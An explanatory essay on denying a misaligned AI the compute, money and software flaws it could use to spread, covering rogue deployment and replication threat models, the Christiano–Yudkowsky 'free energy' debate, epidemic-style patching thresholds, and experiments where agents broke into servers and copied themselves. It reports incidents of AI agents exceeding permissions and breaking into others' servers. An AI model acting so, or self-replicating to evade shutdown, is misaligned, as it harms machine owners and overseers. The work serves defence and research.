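# Limiting the computing resources and exploitable vulnerabilities available to a misaligned AI system

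## What would a misaligned AI need in order to expand?

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most research on the problem tries to keep such goals from forming, or to catch them early. Resource denial is a different precaution that reduces, ahead of time, the things a misaligned system could use to grow or to make itself harder to stop: processors to run on, network connections to move through, and flaws in other people's software that would let it onto their machines. Some advocates compare idle processors and unrepaired software to free energy, available to whichever system reaches it first.

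More resources and fewer interruptions help with almost any goal, so an AI could have reason to expand without anything like ambition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of an AI that manages a company's supply chain. Such a system responds faster with its own processors, and it cannot manage anything while it is switched off. The general argument describes a tendency, and whether a given system acts that way has to be observed. But we can use it to work out most of what a misaligned AI would need without knowing its goal.

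### The file, the chips and the software around them

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is good. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power, mostly from graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that do very many calculations at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stage of training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

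Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) gives figures for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The file is about 119 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary external drive. The model runs on two high-end GPUs, which cloud companies rent out for a total of $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $3,700 to $5,800 a month if run continuously. Two smaller models in the same family need only one GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. The most capable models from leading companies may need substantially more hardware.

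The file containing a model's weights does nothing until a person or program loads it into GPU memory and starts software that feeds it input and collects its output. Turning the model into an agent takes another layer of software, called scaffolding or a harness, which connects the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser and a store of notes. The scaffolding runs the model in a loop in which the model produces an instruction, the scaffolding carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as its next input. Every turn of the loop uses GPUs, so if those GPUs stop, the agent stops too.

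This is why copying is harder for an AI than for an ordinary computer worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine and is usually small enough to run on almost any of them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent creating a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in. Weights copied to a machine with no suitable GPU don't meet this definition because they can't run there. Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs today, although they expect the fraction to rise as capable models shrink and more organisations install the chips.

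With more compute, a misaligned AI could run more copies of itself or let each copy work longer on a problem, which in current models tends to improve the answer. In principle it could also train a better successor, but that would take far more compute. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A compromised GPU server could run another copy of a mid-sized model but would be nowhere near enough to train a new frontier model.

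An agent can operate on a machine with no GPU. Its scaffolding needs little computing power, so it can run on a cheap computer and send each request over the internet, through an API, to a model in a company's data centre. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, think this makes the theft of weights a less central concern than it was, and agents' use of API access a growing one. However, the agent then depends on a company that can see the traffic and close the account, and only a few cloud providers can serve such capable models.

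### Permission, money or a way in

An AI inside its developer's network can get more compute from the developer. AI companies use their own models as agents for research and engineering, and some of that work requires starting computing jobs. An agent allowed to do this could start a job for some other purpose, or request more compute than its task needs and give a plausible reason. This could work without a software vulnerability if the agent's permissions were broader than its task required and nobody examined the job closely.

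Bengio and colleagues distinguish between access and permissions. Access is what a system can reach, such as the internet or a cloud computing account. Permissions are what it is authorized to do, such as run code, open accounts or make payments. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to create new machines or copy weights out, while a customer service chatbot cannot, even if both use the same model. Excess permissions can lead to damage even when a system has no hostile goal. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

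Outside the developer's network, an AI could buy compute, but it would need money and often an identity. Sellers may run a know-your-customer check, which verifies who the buyer is before they provide the service. Grey and Segerie list making money as one component of autonomous replication, and identity checks as one of the few areas where 2025 models still fell short.

Cryptocurrency eases the money half of the problem, since a person or program can hold it without a bank's approval. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that crypto is so easy to exchange for goods and services that being able to acquire it is practically the same as being able to acquire resources. That seems slightly too strong for compute, because a seller who checks customers' identities can turn away a buyer who is able to pay. Buying chips is harder still, because somebody has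 to take delivery and plug them in.

The remaining route is to use other people's machines without permission. The AI pays no rent and faces no identity check, but it needs a way to gain access, and the machines must be useful to it. It can also combine routes, for example by stealing the password to a company's cloud account and renting GPUs at that company's expense. The seller's identity check doesn't prevent this, because the company has already passed it.

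### An office server that misses an update

Suppose an accounting firm runs a file-sharing program on its server so that staff can fetch documents from home. A mistake in the program lets a request written in a certain odd form skip the password page. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they have no permission to do. It may do no harm for years. Once somebody works out a request that reliably gets past the password page, they have an exploit, a working way of using the flaw.

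A zero-day is a software flaw that the program's developers have had zero days to fix. When they learn of it, they write and publish a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A firm's server stays vulnerable until someone installs the patch, which can take weeks if the administrator visits only every other Thursday and the update needs a restart in the middle of tax season. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Attackers may find the flaw easier to exploit during this gap than before it, because the published fix shows where the flaw is.

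The firm may also have an exposed credential, such as a server password that an employee wrote into a file and then put on a public website. Anyone who finds the password can log in as that employee. A patch won't prevent this, because the software is working as designed. The remedy is to change the password, but somebody must first notice that it was exposed.

An accounting firm's server could be useful to a misaligned AI even though it is very unlikely to have a GPU that could run a large model. The server could run the AI's scaffolding. It might also store the login for the firm's cloud account, which the AI could use to rent GPUs, and it is on the same network as the firm's other machines. Flaws in ordinary computers can therefore affect how much compute an AI can get, even when those computers could never host a model.

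### Where the model runs and who can switch it off

How much any particular limit helps depends on where the AI is when it starts to misbehave.

A misaligned AI may be running on its developer's machines and misusing the resources there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents don't need to steal the weights or find GPUs, because the developer has already loaded the weights onto GPUs. The relevant limits are the developer's own rules on which jobs an agent may start, how much compute each job gets and who reads the logs. The developer can also shut everything down if it knows about the rogue deployment.

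The AI may also act on other people's machines while still running on the developer's. 80,000 Hours described an incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To defend against this, the developer can set egress limits, which restrict where data may go from its network or how much may leave, and the owners of the outside machines can patch their software and guard their passwords. Stopping the model still stops the agent, but it does not undo a break-in, and any program the agent has left on someone else's server may keep running.

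The hardest case is a rogue AI, a misaligned system running outside the control of any person or organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes how this could come about through what it calls "rogue replication". In its scenario, one agent or a small set of them gains the ability to copy itself, secure compute and evade shutdown. The resulting population outlives its original task, and no one party has the authority to shut all of it down. An organisation might even believe it had retired agents that were still working in its name. By then, permissions inside the original developer's network are irrelevant, and further expansion depends on whether cloud companies check their customers, how many machines have open flaws, and whether anyone can find the copies and cut them off.

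To reach that point from inside a company, a system has to get its weights out or do without them. Air and colleagues mention that the agent could install a different model, perhaps an open-weight one, on the outside machine. It would then not need to steal its own weights, but this might not count as expansion from the agent's point of view, because the new model would not necessarily pursue the same goal.

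Real cases may not fit a single category. An agent might run its scaffolding on a hijacked server and use a stolen API key to call a model in a commercial data centre. The scaffolding would be beyond anyone's control, but the provider could still stop the agent by closing the account.

### Agents that people release on purpose

Someone can also release an AI deliberately. Air and colleagues call an AI released this way an AI worm, and treat it as a separate threat from an AI that acts on its own initiative. They expect criminals and state-aligned groups to have reasons for building one, including espionage, evading sanctions and keeping a foothold in a network after its owners try to remove them. Bengio and colleagues add two other motives: some people believe that humans should have less control over AI, and some may grow attached to a system and want to free it from its restrictions. The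 researchers consider it very uncertain how common such people are.

Milder examples already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing agents can act highly autonomously, and even earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation.

A human sponsor removes several of the obstacles described above. The sponsor can download an open-weight model, so there are no weights to steal, and can rent the first GPUs under a real name with a real bank card. Verifying the sponsor's identity is therefore not enough, and a know-your-customer check at that stage would have to detect a bad purpose. Once the agent is running by itself and needs a second machine, it again needs money, permission or a way to break in. A patched server is equally hard to break into for an agent that follows its creator's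 instructions and for one that has escaped its developer's control. The same limits therefore apply to both, even though an AI worm that does what its creator intended is not misaligned with that creator.

### What resource denial leaves alone

METR sorts the evidence on rogue deployments into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place). Resource denial mostly reduces opportunity. It does not improve a system's goals, so a misaligned AI can still lie to its users or sabotage its assigned work using only the compute it has for its ordinary job.

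The strategy also does little where people hand over resources willingly. In one of the loss-of-control scenarios in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bollinger and colleagues describe something similar on the scale of a single office. As agents prove useful, their operators check the output less carefully and give up decisions they never meant to give up. An AI that expands this way doesn't need exploits or stolen passwords, and its customers willingly pay for its compute.

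## Why might removing those resources reduce the danger?

In June 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano briefly argued that aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what their developers and users intend, could lower the risk from an unaligned one by consuming the "free energy" it might have used to grow explosively. Christiano was replying to *AGI Ruin*, a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI is likely to kill everyone because nobody knows how to align a very powerful system. Yudkowsky had used the term "free energy" for years, mostly when writing about markets and institutions.

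### Free energy in a market

In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about generalising the idea of an efficient market and guessing where society will or won't be good at getting something that many people want. If every trader could tell that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up until the rise had already happened. In the chapter *An Equilibrium of No Free Energy*, Yudkowsky compares such traders to "a horde of hungry organisms". They feed on predictable price changes until none are left.

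Some wrong prices last because nobody can profit from knowing they are wrong. Yudkowsky points out that the houses in a city can stay overpriced, since there is no practical way to bet against a house. He calls such a market inexploitable. He uses "adequacy" for whether society has taken up the cheap ways of doing good. An adequate medical system would have no well-known but unused way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each.

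By that standard, the accounting firm's unpatched server is a small failure of adequacy. The fix is free, but an outside security expert who notices the flaw earns nothing by repairing it and may break the law by trying. A criminal can profit from the flaw, and a misaligned AI could too. The amount of free energy available therefore depends on what the system looking for it is willing to do, and a law-abiding system will leave some of it unused.

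### Many small steps instead of one decisive act

Christiano gave some examples in the comments under his post. Aligned systems could take the jobs that unaligned ones would have done. They could make computers very hard to hack, and improve the equipment of armies and police so that a misaligned AI would have no great advantage over them. He also imagined AI helping to negotiate and enforce agreements that keep destructive technologies out of reach. A commenter who liked the idea added that the more efficient the stock market is, the less money an unaligned AI can make by trading.

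Christiano was arguing against the search for a "pivotal act", a single action by a powerful aligned AI that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he offers as a stand-in and not as a plan. Christiano thought that searching for such an act gave people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do. Patching one server isn't decisive, but patching a great many might help as much as a pivotal act, without anyone having to gain enough power to impose a solution on everyone else. He also doubted that any AI developer would be able to gain such power, although he said his argument didn't depend on this.

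The argument assumes that a misaligned AI can grow quickly only if the world contains slack, such as unfilled jobs, idle chips and unpatched servers. It also assumes that aligned systems, or ones too weak to be dangerous, can use up most of this slack before a dangerous system gets to it, and that what remains is too little for rapid growth.

### Growth depends on a margin

Suppose a rogue AI rents its GPUs and pays for them with freelance programming. Running one copy costs $5,000 a month, which is within the range that Air and colleagues give for a mid-sized open-weight model. If each copy earns $10,000 a month, it can pay for itself and one more. The number of copies then doubles every month, so one copy becomes 4,096 in a year.

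Suppose thousands of legitimate agents offer the same service, and competition pushes earnings down to $5,500. The population then grows by 10% a month, reaching about three copies after a year. If earnings fall below $5,000, the AI can't pay for even the copy it has.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest change in available resources could turn explosive growth into slow growth. In this example, the competing agents also held the rogue AI back without anybody knowing it existed. This is an advantage of acting in advance, because most other defences against an escaped AI require someone to notice it first.

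The claim that a misaligned AI needs slack to grow is weaker for a rogue deployment inside an AI company, because the only slack it needs there is computing jobs that nobody checks.

### Using things up

Using up a resource keeps it from a rogue AI more reliably in some cases than in others. Once somebody patches a flaw on a server, the flaw is gone from that server, and once a legitimate agent has taken a job, a rogue AI can't earn money from it. But a rogue AI could still get a GPU that is running somebody else's work, either by outbidding the current user or by using an exploit to take over the machine. Putting the world's idle GPUs to work would raise the rental price but do little to prevent theft, so securing GPUs matters more than keeping them busy.

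Spare computing capacity also has uses. The same commenter worried that a more sophisticated economy is often more fragile, because much of the sophistication went into improving peacetime returns rather than surviving a shock. A cloud company with spare GPUs can move its customers onto them while it shuts down a cluster that an AI has taken over. If every chip is booked, the company has to cut off paying customers, and it may hesitate too long. This is a reason to prefer repairing software, which leaves spare capacity intact, to keeping every processor occupied.

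A commenter in a related discussion pointed out that gradual progress in AI isn't enough, because the useful abilities must also arrive before the dangerous ones. If AI learns to break into computers well before it can help repair them on a large scale, gradual progress just prolongs the time those computers are exposed.

AI progress may also be sudden. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger from superhuman AI, gives the example of programs that play the board game Go, which in about a year went from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player within three days, without studying any human games.

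Sudden progress is much easier in Go than in chip manufacturing, because a Go program can practise against itself and needs nothing from the outside world except compute. Searching for software flaws is closer to Go, because an AI can copy a program and probe it privately any number of times. But installing the fixes is slow, because other people have to do it. So a sudden jump in ability could help attackers immediately, before defenders benefit from it.

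### Who would want to do the work?

The commenter who worried about fragility also doubted that ordinary rivalry among companies and governments would use up most of the free energy, even though both already spend a lot on security. Great powers that spy on each other probably end up with better-protected networks than they would have had in a friendlier world. But none of them wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so their rivalry does not give them good defences against one. An AI with different aims could use methods that no human rival had any reason to try.

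Spies and extortionists have little reason to attack, for example, a university's GPU cluster that holds no state secrets or customer data. The cluster probably has some protection, because criminals might want to use it to mine cryptocurrency. But a misaligned AI looking for somewhere to run would value it far more than the university assumed when it set its security budget.

Another commenter described exploitable resources that aligned systems would leave alone even if they could reach them. People may not trust a supposedly aligned AI to secure their nuclear weapons, but an escaped AI wouldn't need their trust to go after those weapons. Some defences would break laws, cross borders or need the consent of too many governments. A misaligned AI could also have a goal that no human shares, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and so nobody else would have been competing for the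 same thing.

This was partly an answer to Christiano's earlier essay on the strategy-stealing assumption. Very roughly, the assumption is that people with aligned AI and comparable resources could do whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, and so keep their share. The commenter liked the essay but drew the opposite conclusion, because attack and defence are different tasks. Copying an attack on a power grid, for example, doesn't protect the grid. An escaped AI would presumably choose whichever domain favoured the attacker most.

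Later in the discussion, another participant suggested that this might be the main point of disagreement between people who favour gradual risk reduction and people who think only a pivotal act will be enough. If only something outrageous can close the worst openings, gradual work won't close them. Ordinary computer security mostly avoids this problem, because installing an update is legal and breaks no taboos, and the people who own the machine usually want it secure.

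### Breaking in to keep others out

Christiano preferred better defences, but he also described a worst case in which aligned AI quickly compromises any vulnerable computer, so that it is already taken when a misaligned AI arrives.

Breaking into vulnerable computers to secure them could protect machines whose owners never install updates, and it could work against flaws that have no patch yet. But doing this without permission is a crime in most countries, even when the intruder means well. It could also do damage, as the Welchia worm did in August 2003. Welchia removed another worm, Blaster, from the machines it entered and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its own traffic clogged their networks.

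The larger difficulty is that developers may be wrong about which AI is aligned. If they misjudge the goals of a system that occupies every vulnerable machine it can find, a misaligned AI will have access to the computers they were trying to keep from it. Somebody else might also steal the means of controlling the system. Patching a machine and then leaving it avoids most of these risks, so occupation makes sense only where patching is impossible, and perhaps not even there.

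### How much has to be removed

The standard model of infectious disease suggests that removing most flaws can be valuable even if some remain. The case for resource denial depends heavily on this, because nobody will remove every flaw.

Let R be the average number of other machines that each compromised machine would compromise before anyone cleans it up, if every machine were vulnerable. If a fraction v of the machines are made immune, for example by patching them, and the attacker picks its targets at random, that fraction of its attempts will fail. Each compromised machine then leads on average to R × (1 − v) others. When this number is below 1, which happens when v > 1 − 1/R, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the spread dies out.

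If each compromised machine would compromise four others when none are immune (R = 4), the threshold for stopping the spread is 1 − 1/4, or 75% immune. At that level, three in four attempts fail, so each compromised machine compromises about one other. If 80% are immune, each compromises 0.8 others on average, and a break-in that starts on one machine reaches an average of five in total before it ends. The other 20% are still unpatched, but most of them are safe because the break-in never reaches them.

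Falling short of the threshold still helps, as the results for R = 4 show.

| Share of machines immune | Others compromised from each machine at first | New machines in the tenth round | Share of all machines eventually compromised in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | about 1,050,000 | 98% |
| 50% | 2 | 1,024 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.2 | about 6 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.8 | fewer than 1 | almost none |

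The third column is an average that starts from one compromised machine and ignores the limit on how many machines exist. The last column assumes a very large network in which machines stay safe once they are cleaned up. Immunising 70% of machines instead of 50% saves nearly a third of all machines from being compromised, although only a fifth more are immunised. The compromise also spreads much more slowly in the early rounds, which gives people time to notice and respond. Faster clean-up also lowers R, because each compromised machine has less time to reach others.

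The value of 4 is only a round number. R for a real AI agent would depend on its skill, the network and how many machines can run what it copies. Researchers have only begun to measure how far agents can spread. Machines without suitable GPUs already count as immune to a full copy of a large model. The count also treats all machines alike, though a single GPU cluster could be more useful to an AI than ten thousand office computers.

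### An attacker that adapts

An AI agent may be able to tell which machines are unpatched before it puts much effort into them, whereas a virus can't seek out unvaccinated people. The agent would therefore waste fewer attempts than the epidemic model assumes. It may also be able to make a great many attempts. If each compromised machine could lead to 100 others in a fully vulnerable world, the share of machines that must be patched to stop the spread rises from 75% to 99%.

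Immunity is less dependable too, because a patch protects only against the flaw it fixes. Suppose 90% of machines are safe from every flaw the AI knows. With R = 4, each compromised machine leads to 0.4 others, which is below the threshold of 1. Then the AI finds a zero-day in a program that runs on a third of all machines, patched and unpatched alike. Now 40% are vulnerable, the original 10% and a third of the rest, and each compromised machine leads to 1.6 others. The outbreak now grows instead of dying out, and prompt updates would not have prevented the change.

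The commenter's third worry, that an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest point rather than a random one, matters here. If an organisation closes nine of the ten ways into its network, an attacker who tries one at random will fail nine times in ten, but a patient attacker will look for the tenth. The commenter concluded that each unit of extra protection takes a very large amount of work because there are so many places to attack.

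That is a serious problem when defending one valuable target, such as the server that holds a leading model's weights, but a smaller one when trying to stop an AI from spreading across machines with thousands of different owners. To spread, the AI needs a way into each machine, so how well defended the machines are on average still affects how fast it can grow.

### Networks with a few very connected machines

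The simple threshold also assumes that all machines are about equally connected. Many real networks are closer to scale-free, where most members have few connections and a handful have enormous numbers. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied such networks in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001), using a mathematical model and data on real computer virus infections. They found that an idealised, infinitely large scale-free network has no threshold, so even a virus that spreads very weakly can persist. In *Immunization of Complex Networks* (2002), they found that immunising machines at random does not stop an outbreak in these networks, even when the immune share is unrealistically high. Immunising the best-connected machines first works far better.

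When a few machines hold most of the links in a network, patching those few can stop an intruder from spreading. Suppose every machine has links to nine others. An intruder arrives by one link and has eight left to try. If half of these succeed, each compromised machine leads to four more, so R is 4. Now suppose the average is still nine, but 99% of the machines have four links each and the remaining 1% have 504 each. That 1% holds 56% of all the link ends, so an intruder who follows a link at random will probably land on one of them and can reach hundreds of others from there. R rises to about 140, and random patching would have to cover more than 99% of machines to stop the spread. Patching only the well-connected 1% lowers R to about 0.66, and the outbreak dies out.

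Real networks are finite, so some threshold exists. Physical cabling also doesn't show which machines an attacker could use to break into others. For an AI agent, the links that matter may be stored passwords. An administrator's laptop that can log in to every server in a company is extremely well connected in this sense, even if it has one network cable. Securing that laptop helps defenders much more than securing an average machine, but an adaptive attacker will be looking for it too.

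### Resources that nobody thought to remove

All of this deals with resources that people know about. An AI far more capable than its opponents could find a new kind of software flaw, or a way of making money that nobody has thought of. Defenders can't use these up in advance, so such a system might still find plenty to exploit when they believe nothing is left.

*Activation Energies and Uncertainty*, a response to Yudkowsky's chapter, raises the same possibility about markets. It asks what hard money is, and whether you can get it, if nobody should expect easy money. Activation energy is the energy a chemical reaction needs before it can start releasing energy. Commenters on Yudkowsky's chapter gave the example of rocket companies, which may be profitable, but only for a founder who can risk a huge amount of capital first. Competition removes the opportunities that are cheap to start but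 leaves many of the expensive ones.

An escaped AI begins with very little, perhaps one hijacked server, and intelligence alone will not give it GPUs. If the easy ways to get more resources are gone, those that remain tend to require money, equipment or time up front. The AI then spends longer at the stage where closing one account or unplugging one machine can stop it. Resource denial can therefore help even if defenders have not anticipated everything the AI might eventually do.

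Christiano also argued that the world would have changed by the time such a capable system arrived. Before any AI could easily overpower humanity, earlier systems would either have caused a disaster by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research, including research on defence. One commenter accepted this but still wasn't reassured, because better research might not help much in domains where attack is inherently easier than defence.

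The strength of the reply depends on the gap between the misaligned AI and the best systems working against it. If the gap is small, defenders can search for the same flaws and the same ways of making money, and will find many of them first. If it is very large, removing a few of these opportunities may delay the AI by only days. A good part of Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2022 disagreement about "free energy" was about how large they expected that gap to be.

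## How far do AI systems get with the compute and flaws available now?

In nearly every experiment on AI self-replication, researchers tell an agent to copy itself and measure whether it can, so the results are evidence about capability. Evidence about whether an agent would do this without being told comes from other tests and from a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026. In the 2025 experiments, researchers mostly gave the agent a machine to move to, while in 2026 it usually had to break into one.

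### Early tests gave agents the machine

Air and colleagues summarise two of the better-known early studies. Xudong Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy of its model, Qwen2.5-32B, in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, a set of tests by Sid Black and colleagues, scored the steps of self-replication separately, including getting resources, taking weights out of a network and setting up a model on new hardware, but did not test the whole process in one go. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

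*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller benchmark. Its hardest task was to copy the agent's code into a neighbouring environment on the same network, and eight models together succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts. It leaves out acquiring compute because buying it was too complicated to simulate.

These results are now outdated, both because the models are old and because none of the tests required an agent to gain access to a machine it had not been given.

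### A web server with a GPU behind it

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in. Each of their main runs used two containers, walled-off environments that behave like separate computers. The agent ran in the first, and the second held a web application the researchers had written with a single security flaw. A prompt told the agent to break in, find the login details stored there, and set up a complete copy of the model and its scaffolding in the second container. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

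Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. It produced a working copy in 9 of the other 47, or 19%. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU, did so in 16 of 48, or 33%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (roughly 10% to 33% for the larger model and 22% to 47% for the smaller), so it isn't clear that the smaller model is better at this.

The researchers recorded how far each run got. The table gives the number of runs that reached each step, leaving out refusals.

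| Step reached | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 47 | 48 | 36 |
| Found the web application | 45 | 48 | 35 |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Took full control of the server | 30 | 28 | 35 |
| Started a second agent to do the copying | 15 | 27 | not used |
| Found the model files | 12 | 27 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 27 | 35 |
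| Started the software that runs the model | 9 | 16 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 9 | 16 | 29 |

Both Qwen models failed in many runs before they gained control of the server. The larger model then failed in half of its remaining runs when the first agent had to start a second agent to do the copying. The researchers had split the job between two agents because the whole job produced more text than the model could take in at once. With the smaller model, the first agent almost always started the second, which always copied the weights, but in 11 of 27 runs it failed to get the copied model running at the destination.

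Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to exceeded text limits and file transfers that timed out, rather than to limits on what the models can do. That seems right, but it isn't reassuring, because better scaffolding could fix both problems.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), but it copied Qwen3.5-122B. It had no access to its own weights, which stay with Anthropic. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can break into an easy server and install a large model there, and calling it self-replication would overstate the result.

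Older versions of Claude were already good at breaking into the server. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of it in all 36 runs but made a working copy of itself in only two. Opus 4.5 made a working copy in six of 37. Nearly all of the improvement over nine months therefore came after the break-in, in moving a huge file and making it run on an unfamiliar machine. The difficulty of those steps had been an unintended defence, which nobody can rely on any longer.

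### Four machines on three continents

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They rented four GPU machines from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different flaw on each of the last three. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

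This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The container experiments provide better evidence of that. Starting from machines that an earlier agent had set up, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of accepted runs at the second link and 6% at the third. Multiplying these by the 19% for the first link gives a three-link chain about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success with one attempt per link. An agent that could retry, or choose among several targets, would succeed much more often.

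The targets were deliberately easy. They had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated requests, and the login details were stored inside the web application, where real companies rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, and every target had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle to self-replication on the real internet, but they didn't test this step. Their success rates therefore apply only once such a server has been found.

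### A week in a simulated company

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, gave an agent more targets and much more time. They built FakeCorp, an isolated network of 33 virtual machines made up of Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated smart devices. Only five counted as having a GPU. Every machine on the network had at least one real-world weakness, such as outdated software, a bad configuration or a default password. The agent began on one attacking machine without knowing the network's layout or where the flaws were. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

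The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the agent and its copies correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched a new copy on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs the worm reached a seventh generation, six rounds of copying after the first.

About 39% of attempts produced a new copy. The agent gained administrator control in 44% of attempts and launched a copy in 88% of those cases. Most break-ins that failed did so because the agent found the right flaw and a sensible way to exploit it, but then made a coding error such as a punctuation mistake. Other copies later returned to these machines and tried again from scratch. A machine with an open flaw therefore remains vulnerable after a failed attempt, so patching protects it more than the attacker's mistakes do.

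The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry, an ordinary worm with a fixed exploit, infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. The number of machines the AI worm held rose roughly linearly at first and then levelled off. These runs therefore did not show the exponential growth that people worry about, although a network of 33 machines leaves little room for it.

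### Where the worm's compute came from

Guan and colleagues describe a worm that runs on stolen compute. When it takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs its model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their requests to that GPU.

The seven-day runs did not fully test whether the worm could spread using stolen compute. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated companies at once, so a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every copy, whichever machines the worm had taken. They tested the theft of compute separately, on machines with real GPUs attached. The agent installed the model, got it running and launched a new copy in 69% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly.

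They also gave the model a lot of help. It kept making errors when it installed software on unfamiliar machines, so they built tools that handled most of the installation. Other parts of the scaffolding reminded the model what it had already tried and made it give up on approaches that weren't working. They have withheld the details. The 62% therefore reflects a weak model plus a lot of expert engineering. A criminal group could pay for similar engineering, but a rogue AI would have to do it itself.

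FakeCorp was also easy to spread through. All its machines were vulnerable, so the immune share in the epidemic model was zero. Each machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or had anyone defending it.

### Flaws newer than the model

An AI agent can exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Guan and colleagues tested this by adding three machines with flaws made public in April and May 2026, after their model's training had ended. The agent could look up public information about the flaws while it worked, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%).

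The rate varied from 13 of 27 on a notebook program that data scientists use to 15 of 17 on one of two Linux flaws. For the Linux flaws, a single document with published instructions was enough. The agent adapted those instructions to the target machine, as most human attackers do, without discovering anything itself. A small model that anyone can download can do this, so the supply of flaws such a worm can use grows every time somebody publishes one. The worm can keep using each flaw for as long as the patch gap lasts.

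The models in these two studies are already behind the best open-weight ones. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits by itself. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could do this at a sophisticated level, and restricted access to it. A worm built on GLM-5.3 would probably make fewer of the coding mistakes that held back the one in FakeCorp.

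### Television boxes instead of data centres

The shortage of exposed GPU servers would matter less if a capable model could run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, studied this in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026). A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did more capable models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

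华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes a test in which GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs, and seven in the other. In a separate experiment, which didn't involve an AI taking over any machines, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, or roughly 18 words a minute. An agent may need to write thousands of words to break into one machine.

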